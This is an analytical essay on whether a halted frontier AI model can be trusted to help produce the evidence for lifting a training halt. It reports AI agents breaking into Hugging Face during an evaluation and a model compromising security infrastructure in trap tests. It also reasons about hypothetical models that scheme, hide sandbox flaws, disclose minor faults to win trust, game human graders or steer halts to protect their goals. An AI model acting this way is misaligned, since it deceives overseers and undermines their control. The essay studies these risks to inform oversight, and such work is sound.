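# Using a halted AI model to produce the evidence for resuming AI training

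## Training halts and the evidence needed to lift them

A training halt is a stop to the further training of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The halts discussed here begin when a developer finds that a particular model can do something dangerous, or catches it doing so, and stops training until someone has shown that training can safely continue. The halted model is the one whose capability or conduct set off the halt. Resumption evidence is the tests, research and arguments that people offer for restarting training.

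Producing that evidence is hard technical work, much of it AI research and computer security, and the halted model may be better at it than anyone else available to the developer. But if the developer uses the model, the case for lifting the halt relies partly on output from the system whose safety is in doubt. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the evidence has to show and which parts the model supplied.

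### A written trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, contains one of the more explicit rules for halting. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in an area when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It reaches the Critical level when it creates a new way to cause such harm, with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

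OpenAI's Framework requires safeguards before a High model is released and during a Critical model's development, even if OpenAI never intends to release the Critical model. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". The sensible reading is that the halt lasts until OpenAI has both written the standard and met it, because the Framework elsewhere requires that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The halt clause alone requires only that the standard be written. The 2025 version did not specify the Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level.

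At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The group can choose whether to ask outside experts for an opinion. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without those safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

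Other companies have similar clauses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies companies had published. That count predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. All twelve adopted their policies voluntarily.

### Halting together, and whether anyone must

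A company that halts training alone puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that continue, so some proposals would have developers stop at the same point. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

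The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Lower scores are better. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that companies split text into tokens differently. Log-perplexity is a model's total prediction loss on a text divided by the number of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. The one that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70, while the one that splits it into 1,300 scores 0.54 and looks far more advanced. Dividing by the number of words or characters instead would remove this distortion, and Pachocki allowed for "other measurements". However, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist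 Jakub Pachocki* noted, he named neither a first limit nor a starting date.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He instead wants a law that lets regulators block the training of models that pass set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Companies that coordinate without such a law might breach antitrust rules, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reported that Amodei had asked for a waiver.

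Training can resume in stages. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) models an agreement between states as a cap on the computing power used to train a single AI, with the cap rising each time a condition is met. Ending the agreement is a special case of relaxing it. A cap is weaker than a halt, because better data and algorithms would still improve models under it, but the same stepwise approach would work for a company resuming its training runs one at a time.

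Companies have imposed the halts so far on themselves, and no binding halt appears to be in force as of the end of November 2026. thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who complained around June that no federal law governed how companies build the most powerful systems and that no agency had clear authority to step in. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September, did not create such a law or authority, and Trump himself called it "morally binding". A bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI is only a proposal, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported. California's Senate Bill 53 may come closest to compelling a halt, because it requires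 large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A halting clause in such a framework could therefore carry some legal weight, though the developer drafts the clause.

### Three claims that the evidence may have to support

"It is safe to resume" can mean at least three things: that the halted model is safe to keep and use, that the safeguards around it are adequate, or that further training is acceptable. Evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

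A halt may also cover keeping and using a model that already exists. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are on the developer's servers, and staff will want to run it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped some training and some use of its frontier models.

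Safeguards include the sandbox (a sealed environment in which a model's code runs), monitoring, and limits on what the model can reach. The Preparedness Framework lists claims that a developer might make about misalignment, where a model would cause harm of its own accord. Two are about the model's character, namely that it applies human values consistently or that it follows instructions reliably. Others are about its circumstances, such as that oversight would catch a harmful action or that the system gives the model no channel through which to act. Claims about circumstances could be true even of a hostile model, which makes them attractive when nobody is sure what the model is like. But they only apply to a given level of capability, so a sandbox that holds today's model may not hold the next one.

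Whether further training is acceptable is the hardest of the three to settle, because it concerns a model that does not exist yet. Training changes the weights, so a test of the halted model describes only the starting point. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour) on hold while it did smaller runs and observed the resulting models. Those observations are relevant evidence, but someone still has to argue that they will hold for a larger run.

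Either of these claims can be true without the other. A developer might reasonably keep using a model under safeguards while judging the next training run too dangerous. It might also permanently withdraw a model from use and resume training from an earlier version with a different method.

### The structure of a safety case

Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to make this sort of argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A decision to resume training needs a wider scope, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well, including training. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

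A safety case has a claim, some evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a developer might want to restart a training run in which the model writes and executes code. The developer claims that none of this code can reach the public internet. It argues that the code runs in a sandbox with no outside connection and that the network behind the sandbox also blocks internet traffic, so code could get out only if both barriers failed at once. Its evidence is the network logs and the results of red-teaming, in which specialists tried to break each barrier and failed.

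The claim could be false even if all of that evidence is sound. For example, a shared internal service that nobody considered might connect to both the sandbox and the internet. Or one flaw might defeat both barriers, in which case the argument's assumption that they are separate is wrong. Reviewers of a safety case therefore have to examine the argument as well as the evidence, and look for what the argument leaves out.

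### Four roles for the halted model

This format doesn't specify who does the work. In the example, a model could have attacked the sandbox, drafted the argument or graded the red team's results. The reason to use a model is that it may work faster and better than the people available. OpenAI says it expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models, and some researchers think human effort alone would take too long.

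Halts tend to leave room for safety research. When OpenAI began moving suspended work on its Astra model into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. Amodei's proposed law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next generation, but according to Diario TI he would exempt safety work. Developers could therefore use a halted model for research that bears on whether to lift the halt.

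It could take part in four quite different ways.

| Role | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | People test the model | OpenAI sets traps for Astra and counts how often it takes the bait |
| Tool | The model does set tasks | A model runs simulated attacks on its developer's network, as OpenAI plans |
| Author | The model makes findings and arguments | A halted model devises a training method and writes the paper claiming that it prevents deception (hypothetical) |
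| Judge | The model grades evidence | An automated investigator reads an agent's actions and decides whether to raise an alarm |

Evidence from a suspect model need not be circular when the model is the subject of a test. Epistemic circularity means supporting a source's reliability with evidence that one accepts only by relying on that source. A test of behaviour can avoid this because the testers observe what the model does and need not believe what it says. The traps in the table come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents had been running when they broke into Hugging Face, and checked whether a model would try to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

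The result could still mislead, because Astra might have recognised the traps, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. If Astra did recognise them, the test would be weak but not circular, and researchers can try to disguise the next one better. The evidence would be circular if researchers asked the model whether it would ever sabotage its overseers and took the answer as true, because that testimony is only as reliable as the model is honest.

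Using the model as a tool still involves some reliance on it. An engineer can check any hole it reports in the network, but if it reports none, the engineer has to trust that it searched properly.

A model that writes the paper has far more discretion. It picks the experiments, decides which results to report and explains what they mean, so a reader could check every statement in the finished paper and still not learn of an experiment that went badly. A reader who accepts the paper as a fair account is assuming much of what the halt put in question.

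Using a halted model as the judge is worse still, because the judge is there to catch everyone else's mistakes. If the model grades its own research, any flaw that distorted the research can also distort the grade. OpenAI's monitoring is a partial example. Its automated investigators examine what agents do and raise alerts, and staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. People therefore review the alerts, but that rule gives them nothing to review when an investigator fails to raise an alert when it should. OpenAI did not name the models behind the investigators when it described them in August, and it would matter a good deal if Astra were monitoring other instances of itself.

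### Capability and conduct

A halted model's statements are more credible after some kinds of halt than after others. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. This was a capability trigger, based on what the model could do, and having a capability is not evidence that a model would misuse it. The Hugging Face break-in was a conduct trigger, because agents had gone beyond what anyone authorised them to do. Only misconduct gives direct reason to doubt a model's honesty, and an agent that oversteps its limits but reports this accurately has given less reason to distrust its reports than one that hides what it did.

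A halt triggered by a model's capability does not show whether the model is honest. But a developer would have more trouble detecting dishonesty in a highly capable model, so a clean test record from such a model should reassure people less than the same record from a weaker one.

Some delays are not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one. Amodei said this was true of Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). In such cases the company only wants more time, and there is no halted model.

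OpenAI cited both triggers, the break-in and Astra's capabilities, for its slowdown that August. The pause covered some of Astra's training even though Astra had taken no part in the break-in. Anyone weighing evidence that Astra helped to produce would have to decide how much the conduct of other OpenAI models counts against that evidence.

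## Why a model's evidence for its own safety proves little by itself

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that an honest man and a liar would both say yes, so the answer is useless.

Nobody is likely to lift a training halt because of one such answer. A halted model would more probably contribute months of experiments, code and analysis. This work can have the same defect as a bare assurance, even though it may look like much better evidence. Philosophers have explained why with examples as simple as a fuel gauge.

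### Track records that rely on the source

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, looked for a way to show that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it tends to give people true beliefs in the conditions they normally encounter. The simplest way is to compile a track record by counting how many of a large sample of beliefs formed by looking and listening were true, and to conclude that perception is reliable if the share is high, say 97%. But checking those beliefs requires using the same senses whose reliability Alston is trying to establish. For example, he can check a belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window by looking out of the window, sending someone else to look, or examining a photograph, all of which rely on someone's sight.

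The premises of this argument are reports about goldfinches and the like, and the person making it has no grounds for those reports except the senses. The circularity is not obvious, because "perception is reliable" is not one of the premises and a reader could check every step without finding a mistake in the logic. A developer would be in the same position if it asked a halted model to review a thousand of its own past answers and concluded that the model was honest because it rated 97% of them honest.

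Alston thought such an argument could still support its conclusion, because a person can have good reason to believe what she sees without first proving that her eyes work. She would then have good reason to accept the premises, and the argument can pass that support on to the conclusion. But it cannot rationally persuade someone who seriously doubts the conclusion, because that person will doubt the premises as well. Alston later conceded that a believer in crystal balls could argue the same way. *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) calls his overall position "surprisingly divided".

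A training halt is in place because someone is not convinced that training is safe. A circular argument is a poor basis for lifting the halt, mainly because it gives that person no good reason to change their mind.

### A fuel gauge checked against itself

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge works, but she has never had any reason to think so. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge was right. After weeks of judging the gauge right every day, she concludes that it is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping.

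Roxanne recorded ten days in a row on which her gauge matched the tank, but she never looked in the tank, so she would have recorded ten matches whatever the gauge did. Ten genuine matches would have been excellent evidence that the gauge worked. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) considers a gauge with five possible readings. If it gave them at random, the chance of its being right ten days in a row would be about one in ten million.

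It is hard to say which step she got wrong. Stewart Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge in 2002. If a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that it is reliable, then Roxanne knows how full her tank is just by reading a working gauge, and the rest of her reasoning seems to follow. If she must first know that the gauge is reliable, she needs another source to establish that, and the same requirement applies to that source. Her sources are limited, so she would eventually have to rely on one she had already used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there is no completely satisfactory solution.

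Barnett answers that Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she believed the gauge's fuel reading. He compares her with Raymond, who visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes. Raymond's mistake is easier to see because the stranger is talking about himself. Barnett argues that the two mistakes are the same, because neither Roxanne nor Raymond had grounds to trust the source on any subject, including its own reliability.

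If Barnett is right, a halted model's answers to technical questions need as much independent support as its statements about itself. A developer therefore gains nothing by avoiding questions about the model's honesty or safety and asking only whether a sandbox has holes or whether an experiment supports a new training method.

Barnett thinks people should believe an unverified source in proportion to its expected reliability, rather than ignore it altogether. Expected reliability is the average of the source's possible levels of reliability, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions and is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing. Its expected reliability is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%, so a listener should ordinarily be 75% confident in each answer. Asking a thousand questions gives her no reason to go above 75% unless she learns from elsewhere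 whether some of the answers were correct. If she goes higher without that evidence, she is implicitly assuming that the source is more likely to be perfect than she had thought.

### Investigations that cannot go badly

Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell Me You Love Me*, locates a further fault in Roxanne's procedure. She knew before she started that she would never find the gauge to be wrong. He calls this a no-lose investigation and defines it by three conditions:

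1. At the start, the investigator has no adequate reason to believe the claim.
2. She knows that the investigation will not give her reason to believe the claim is false.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will give her reason to believe it.

Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of evidence can allow all three at once, except in some odd cases such as those involving memory loss. An investigation can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it.

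He illustrates this with a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. The jester must tell true tales if the rumour is true and invent convincing ones if it is false. Every tale he tells is true, but the king learns nothing about the rumour, because he would have heard similar tales if it were false.

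A developer might tell a halted model to produce the strongest possible case for resuming training, without realizing that a capable model would produce a strong case whether or not resuming was safe. The staff might then be impressed by how good the case was, even though they should have expected that from the start.

The definition depends on what the investigator knows beforehand, so a favourable result is not suspicious in itself. Titelbaum gives the example of someone drilling where there is certain to be oil. The driller doesn't know the oil is there, so as far as they know, the drilling could fail. OpenAI's trap tests look more like drilling than like the king's order, because an earlier model had often taken the bait and OpenAI had good reason to think a bad result was possible. A developer can help others judge whether a bad result was possible by writing down, before the work starts,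 which findings would keep the halt in place.

Some philosophers object that Roxanne made no independent check, such as putting a dipstick in the tank. Titelbaum points out that they say very little about what "independent" means, and suggests it may partly mean that the person checking could see a negative result if there were one. That standard is useful for judging evidence for resuming training. A second instrument does not help if its readings reach the staff only through the halted model, which might leave out the bad ones.

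### The objection that every source is circular

One could object that this argument would also undermine trust in human faculties. Alston argued that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning can plausibly be treated as basic sources, meaning that any otherwise good argument for the reliability of one of them has to use premises drawn from that same source. For example, people cannot test memory without remembering the results. If this kind of circularity always made an argument fail, nobody would have grounds to trust anything, and it would be odd to hold a language model to a standard that human memory cannot meet.

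Michael Bergmann accepts much of this. He argues that anyone who rejects general scepticism and thinks some beliefs need no supporting argument must accept some epistemic circularity. He thinks the circularity is harmful when a person doubts the source or ought to. If I suspect that my colour vision is faulty, I cannot settle the question by looking at some tomatoes and seeing that they are red, because my suspicion extends to how the tomatoes look to me. He also imagines a juror who doubts a witness called Hank, then decides that Hank is trustworthy after hearing that Hank has said so himself. A person who has never had reason to question her eyesight is in a much better position than that juror.

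Bondy and Delaplante (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, reject Bergmann's distinction between good and bad circular arguments. They compare a circular argument to smelling milk with a heavy cold. The milk would smell fine whether or not it had gone off, so the smell gives no reason to drink it. On their view, this is true even if the person never thought to worry about the milk. They tentatively conclude that epistemically circular arguments are never legitimate. They do not fully answer the worry about scepticism, which they set aside to concentrate on Bergmann's distinction.

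A training halt does not require anyone to settle this dispute, because a model is not a basic source. People can often check a model's work without using the model, whereas they cannot check perception without using perception. They can run the code themselves, repeat an experiment or read the network logs, and for some claims a program can verify a formal proof. People rely on perception to check perception because they have nothing else to use, but a developer mostly lacks that excuse for relying on its model. If the developer let the model do so much of the work that no one else could tell whether the results were right, the model would start to resemble a basic source, and the developer could no longer find out whether it deserved to be treated as one.

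### Which halts give a reason for doubt

Bergmann's condition applies most clearly to a halt that began with misconduct the model tried to hide. In Astra's case, the problem is misconduct by the developer's other models. That gives weaker grounds for doubt, and how weak depends on what the models have in common.

Capability halts are harder to classify, because they provide no evidence about whether the model lies. However, Bergmann counts withholding judgement about a source as a form of serious doubt, and a developer that has never established whether its model is honest arguably should withhold judgement. Even if that reading is too strict, Roxanne's example still applies. She had no reason either to trust or to distrust her gauge, and her argument still failed.

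So the model's own assurances cannot establish that it is safe after either kind of halt. The kind of halt affects how suspicious the developer should be at the start, and therefore how much evidence it needs from other sources. A company that delays training without an incident may have less reason for suspicion, but its model's unchecked assurances are no more informative.

### A calculation with one model and one checker

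In the examples of the king, the milk and the fuel gauge, the evidence was as likely to appear if the claim was false as if it was true. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, can express this in numbers.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance its halted model is misaligned. The model writes a safety case concluding that it is aligned and that training can resume. Assume that an aligned model would produce a favourable case like this 90% of the time, and that a misaligned model would also do so 90% of the time, because it is skilled and has a reason to deceive.

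Imagine 1,000 halts that fit this description. In 200 of them the model is misaligned, and in 800 it is aligned. The misaligned models produce 180 favourable cases and the aligned ones produce 720. A developer holding a favourable case is therefore looking at one of 900, of which 180 come from misaligned models:

180 / (180 + 720) = 20%

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Here both probabilities are 0.9, so the ratio is 1 and the evidence should not change the developer's mind.

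Now add a checker, which is a person, program or model that tests a finding made by another. Let the checker reject a share *c* of the false cases and none of the true ones. In this simple model, every favourable case from a misaligned model is false and every one from an aligned model is true. All 720 true cases survive, along with 180 × (1 − *c*) false ones. A case that survives is now 0.9 / (0.9 × (1 − *c*)) times as probable from an aligned model as from a misaligned one. The 0.9s cancel, and the likelihood ratio is 1 / (1 − *c*). The probability that the model is misaligned, given that its case survived, is

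180(1 − *c*) / (180(1 − *c*) + 720) = (1 − *c*) / (5 − *c*)

| Share of false cases rejected (*c*) | False cases that survive, out of 180 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 10 | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 20 | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | About 2 | 100 | 0.25% |

To bring the chance down to 1%, a developer would need a checker that catches about 96% of false cases (*c* ≈ 0.96). A checker that catches half of them would leave the chance at more than half its original value.

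In this model, the strength of the evidence depends only on the checker. If the halted AI wrote better, so that aligned and misaligned versions both produced favourable cases 99% of the time, every percentage in the table would stay the same. In practice, better writing might weaken the evidence, because more persuasive false cases are harder to catch, which would lower *c*.

The *c* a developer needs also depends on the starting suspicion, which varies with the kind of halt. With a prior of 5%, which might suit a capability halt with no sign of misconduct, a *c* of about 0.81 is enough to reach 1%, so the checker can let through nearly one false case in five. With a prior of 50%, after a model has hidden serious misconduct, the developer needs a *c* of about 0.99, so the checker can let through only about one false case in a hundred.

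### Loosening the assumptions

Real checkers also reject some true cases. If a checker rejects half of the false cases and a fifth of the true ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, and the 20% falls only to about 13.5%. If it rejects half of everything, the ratio goes back to 1. A strict reviewer is therefore not necessarily informative, so it helps to know how often a review process rejects good work as well as bad.

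The developer also won't know *c* exactly. It could estimate *c* by planting false cases and counting how many the checker catches, but cases written by people may be easier to catch than those written by a highly capable model. Suppose the developer thinks *c* is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.5. The chance of misalignment after a successful check is then about 6.4%, five times what it would be if *c* were known to be 0.95. If the developer asked the halted model to estimate *c*, it would again be relying on a model that may be misaligned.

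Some of the assumptions were too pessimistic. A misaligned model may not be good enough to produce a convincing false case. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, against 90% for an aligned model, a favourable case has a likelihood ratio of 3 before anyone checks it, and the probability of misalignment falls from 20% to about 7.7%. A large body of work can be worth more than a single assurance, partly because a model that is bad at deception will probably contradict itself if it produces enough. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that it can be reasonable to judge a witness by the witness's own testimony if there is plenty of it and the listener examines it critically.

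Checking for contradictions helps less when the deceiver is skilled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar contrast for eyesight. If vision failed at random, people would notice because what they saw would keep contradicting itself, but if it failed systematically, they might go on believing it was reliable. A model that set out to deceive would try to keep its story consistent, and if it was halted for its exceptional capabilities, there is little reason to assume it would do this badly. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour under test weaker evidence.

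A misaligned model might also have no reason to deceive anyone about the halt. The harm it would do might come from a goal unrelated to whether training resumes, and it might report its own faults frankly if asked to look for them. If half of the misaligned models the developer might have are like this, and only the other half produce a favourable case, the likelihood ratio is 2. A favourable case then lowers the chance of misalignment from 20% to 11%, as it would with a checker with a *c* of 0.5.

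The 11% chance of misalignment is not quite as comforting as it looks, because all of it is the chance of scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. Before the safety case, the 20% chance of misalignment was split evenly between models that would conceal their faults and models that would not. The safety case ruled out the second kind. This lowered the overall chance of misalignment from 20% to 11% but raised the chance of scheming from 10% to 11%.

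Another assumption is that all copies and versions of the model act alike. A developer can compare the outputs of many copies, and it may also have versions from different points in training. Suppose it asks ten copies to look for problems, each copy of a misaligned model has a 10% chance of revealing one, and copies of an aligned model have none to reveal. If the copies vary independently, all ten copies of a misaligned model will give clean reports only about 35% of the time, and ten clean reports lower the probability of misalignment from 20% to 8%. But if whatever leads one copy to conceal a problem leads all of them to conceal it, the other nine clean reports add nothing to the first. The developer would need evidence about which case is closer to the truth before counting the reports separately.

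All of these figures treat an aligned model's case as true, which is generous, since an honest model can still be mistaken.

### What the model stands to gain

A halt may determine whether the halted model stays in use and whether anyone trains it further. The model has a stake in this if training has left it inclined to act in ways that favour one outcome over another, whether or not it has desires as people do.

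When a model has a stake in resuming training, its case for resuming can be evidence against its own safety. Suppose that an honest, aligned model often finds real problems with the plan to resume, and so produces a favourable case only 60% of the time, while a misaligned model that would benefit from resuming produces one 90% of the time. If no one checks the work, a favourable case should raise the estimated chance that the model is misaligned from 20% to about 27%.

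A model's stake in the outcome also means that its good news deserves less trust than its bad news. Barnett applies his rule about expected reliability only where a source is equally believable whether it answers yes or no, and a model with a stake doesn't meet that condition. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a sandbox has a hole and a 20% chance that the model is misaligned. An aligned model reports accurately, while a misaligned one always reports that there is no hole. The model's reports are right 90% of the time on average, but a report of no hole is right only about 83% of the time, because some of those reports come from a misaligned model hiding a hole. A report of a hole is always right, because in this example only an aligned model would make it.

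Lawyers treat an admission against a witness's own interests in much the same way. But a misaligned model might report a few minor holes to earn trust while hiding a serious one. Confirming the minor holes would show that the model can find holes, but not that it had reported all of them.

A misaligned model might want the halt lifted, but it might also want it to continue. If it could pursue its goals only while in use, it would have reason to help lift the halt. But further training could change its goals, so a model inclined to protect them might do better if the halt continued. It could exaggerate the dangers of the next training run while insisting that it was safe to keep running. In that case, a developer that relaxed its checks whenever the model warned about training would be relaxing them for the reports it should distrust.

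## How a model with no intent to deceive can mislead

Even if a developer could establish that its halted model was not scheming, it would still need to know whether the model's research was right. An honest model can make mistakes that its readers fail to notice.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such mistakes alone could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and each generation of agents helps to assess the next. This research produces an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming, perhaps presented as a safety case. Bowkis and colleagues think that even if none of the agents is scheming, the estimate could survive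 extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong.

Scheming, in their sense, requires a hidden objective, so a model that cheats on a coding test just to get a better score is not scheming. Their argument therefore covers models that sometimes misreport their work, as well as models that believe everything they report.

### Tasks that people grade badly

Some research tasks are crisp, meaning they have clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Examples include proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done them well.

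Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise because human judgement of the answers is systematically flawed. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's alignment is one of these tasks. Fuzziness alone is not a serious problem. For example, it is hard to specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses well, so they can tell when a model is wrong.

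Researchers cannot put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internal workings, or experiments on weaker models deliberately given a flaw. Someone then has to judge how well the proxy predicts what the powerful model would do in that position. Work on making models more capable is easier, since researchers can usually train a model, score it on a benchmark and adjust the training.

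Tasks that look well defined also require judgement. A model that red-teams another has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a setting in which they might appear, interpret what happened and decide how to present it. A reviewer could confirm that all the code ran correctly without noticing that the model had looked for the wrong behaviour.

This affects some claims about resuming training more than others. Whether a sandbox blocks a particular route to the internet is a fairly clear-cut question, but whether observations of small training runs will hold for a much larger one is a vague question, and people have little experience of being right or wrong about it.

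### Why the errors may be harder to find

Human scientists also misjudge evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human alignment research contains undetected errors, but give several reasons to expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to find.

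One reason a model can mislead without intending to is that developers train models partly on human approval. When a task is hard to supervise, a wrong answer that convinces the judge earns as much reward as a correct one. Training therefore tends to remove only the mistakes that people notice.

Suppose that among 100 papers by an early model, 20 contain an obvious error and another five contain a subtle one, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, they catch 18.5 of the 25 errors, or 74%. If further training removes every obvious error, the same reviewers will catch only 10% of those that remain. The value of *c* in the earlier calculation will have fallen from 0.74 to 0.1, even though the reviewers are just as skilled as before.

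However, the number of flawed papers that get past reviewers has also fallen, from 6.5 to 4.5, even though the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. For more to get through, training would have to create new subtle errors, which could happen if a model learned that a persuasive shortcut earns as much approval as a sound experiment. If the five subtle errors became 15, then 13.5 flawed papers would get through, about twice as many as at the start. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether training creates new subtle errors. Either way, a developer would be wrong to assume that a catch rate measured on an older model's work applies to a newer model's.

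Models may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test can see the filename. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. This mistake is easy to fix once someone spots it, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might realise it is being tested from details that no human reviewer would check.

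In future, the model's arguments may be too difficult for people to understand. A solution for aligning a superhuman system could depend on concepts that humans don't have, or on patterns that a model has picked up from more data than anyone could read. This reason is the most speculative, and a developer could avoid the problem for now by refusing to resume training because of an argument its staff cannot follow.

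More training will not necessarily fix any of this. If human judges are wrong about a task, training a model to please them teaches it their mistakes. A developer could train the model on easier tasks and hope that its skill carries over, but someone would have to grade the hard tasks correctly to confirm that it did.

### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper it relies on is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, each providing evidence that the next model is not scheming. They give no numbers, but we can use illustrative ones to see how large the error could be.

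Suppose there is a 20% chance at the outset that the model is scheming, so the odds are 1 to 4. Each paper favours "not scheming" by 3 to 1, meaning that its result was three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, each one divides the odds by three:

1/4 × (1/3)¹⁰ = 1/236,196

That is a probability of about 0.0004%, which would satisfy almost anyone.

But all ten papers might share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, a theory that training selects one of the many characters a language model has learned to play. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is, the papers would have been favourable whether or not the model was scheming.

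Imagine 1,000 such cases, 200 with a scheming model and 800 without. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every paper be favourable when the model is not scheming. In 180 of the 200 scheming cases the assumption is true, so each paper has only a one-in-three chance of being favourable, and all ten almost never are (180/59,049, or about 0.003 cases). In the other 20 the assumption is false and all ten papers are favourable every time. The chance that the model is scheming, given ten favourable papers, is therefore

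20.003 / (20.003 + 800) ≈ 2.4%

This is almost 6,000 times the figure for independent papers.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if a shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

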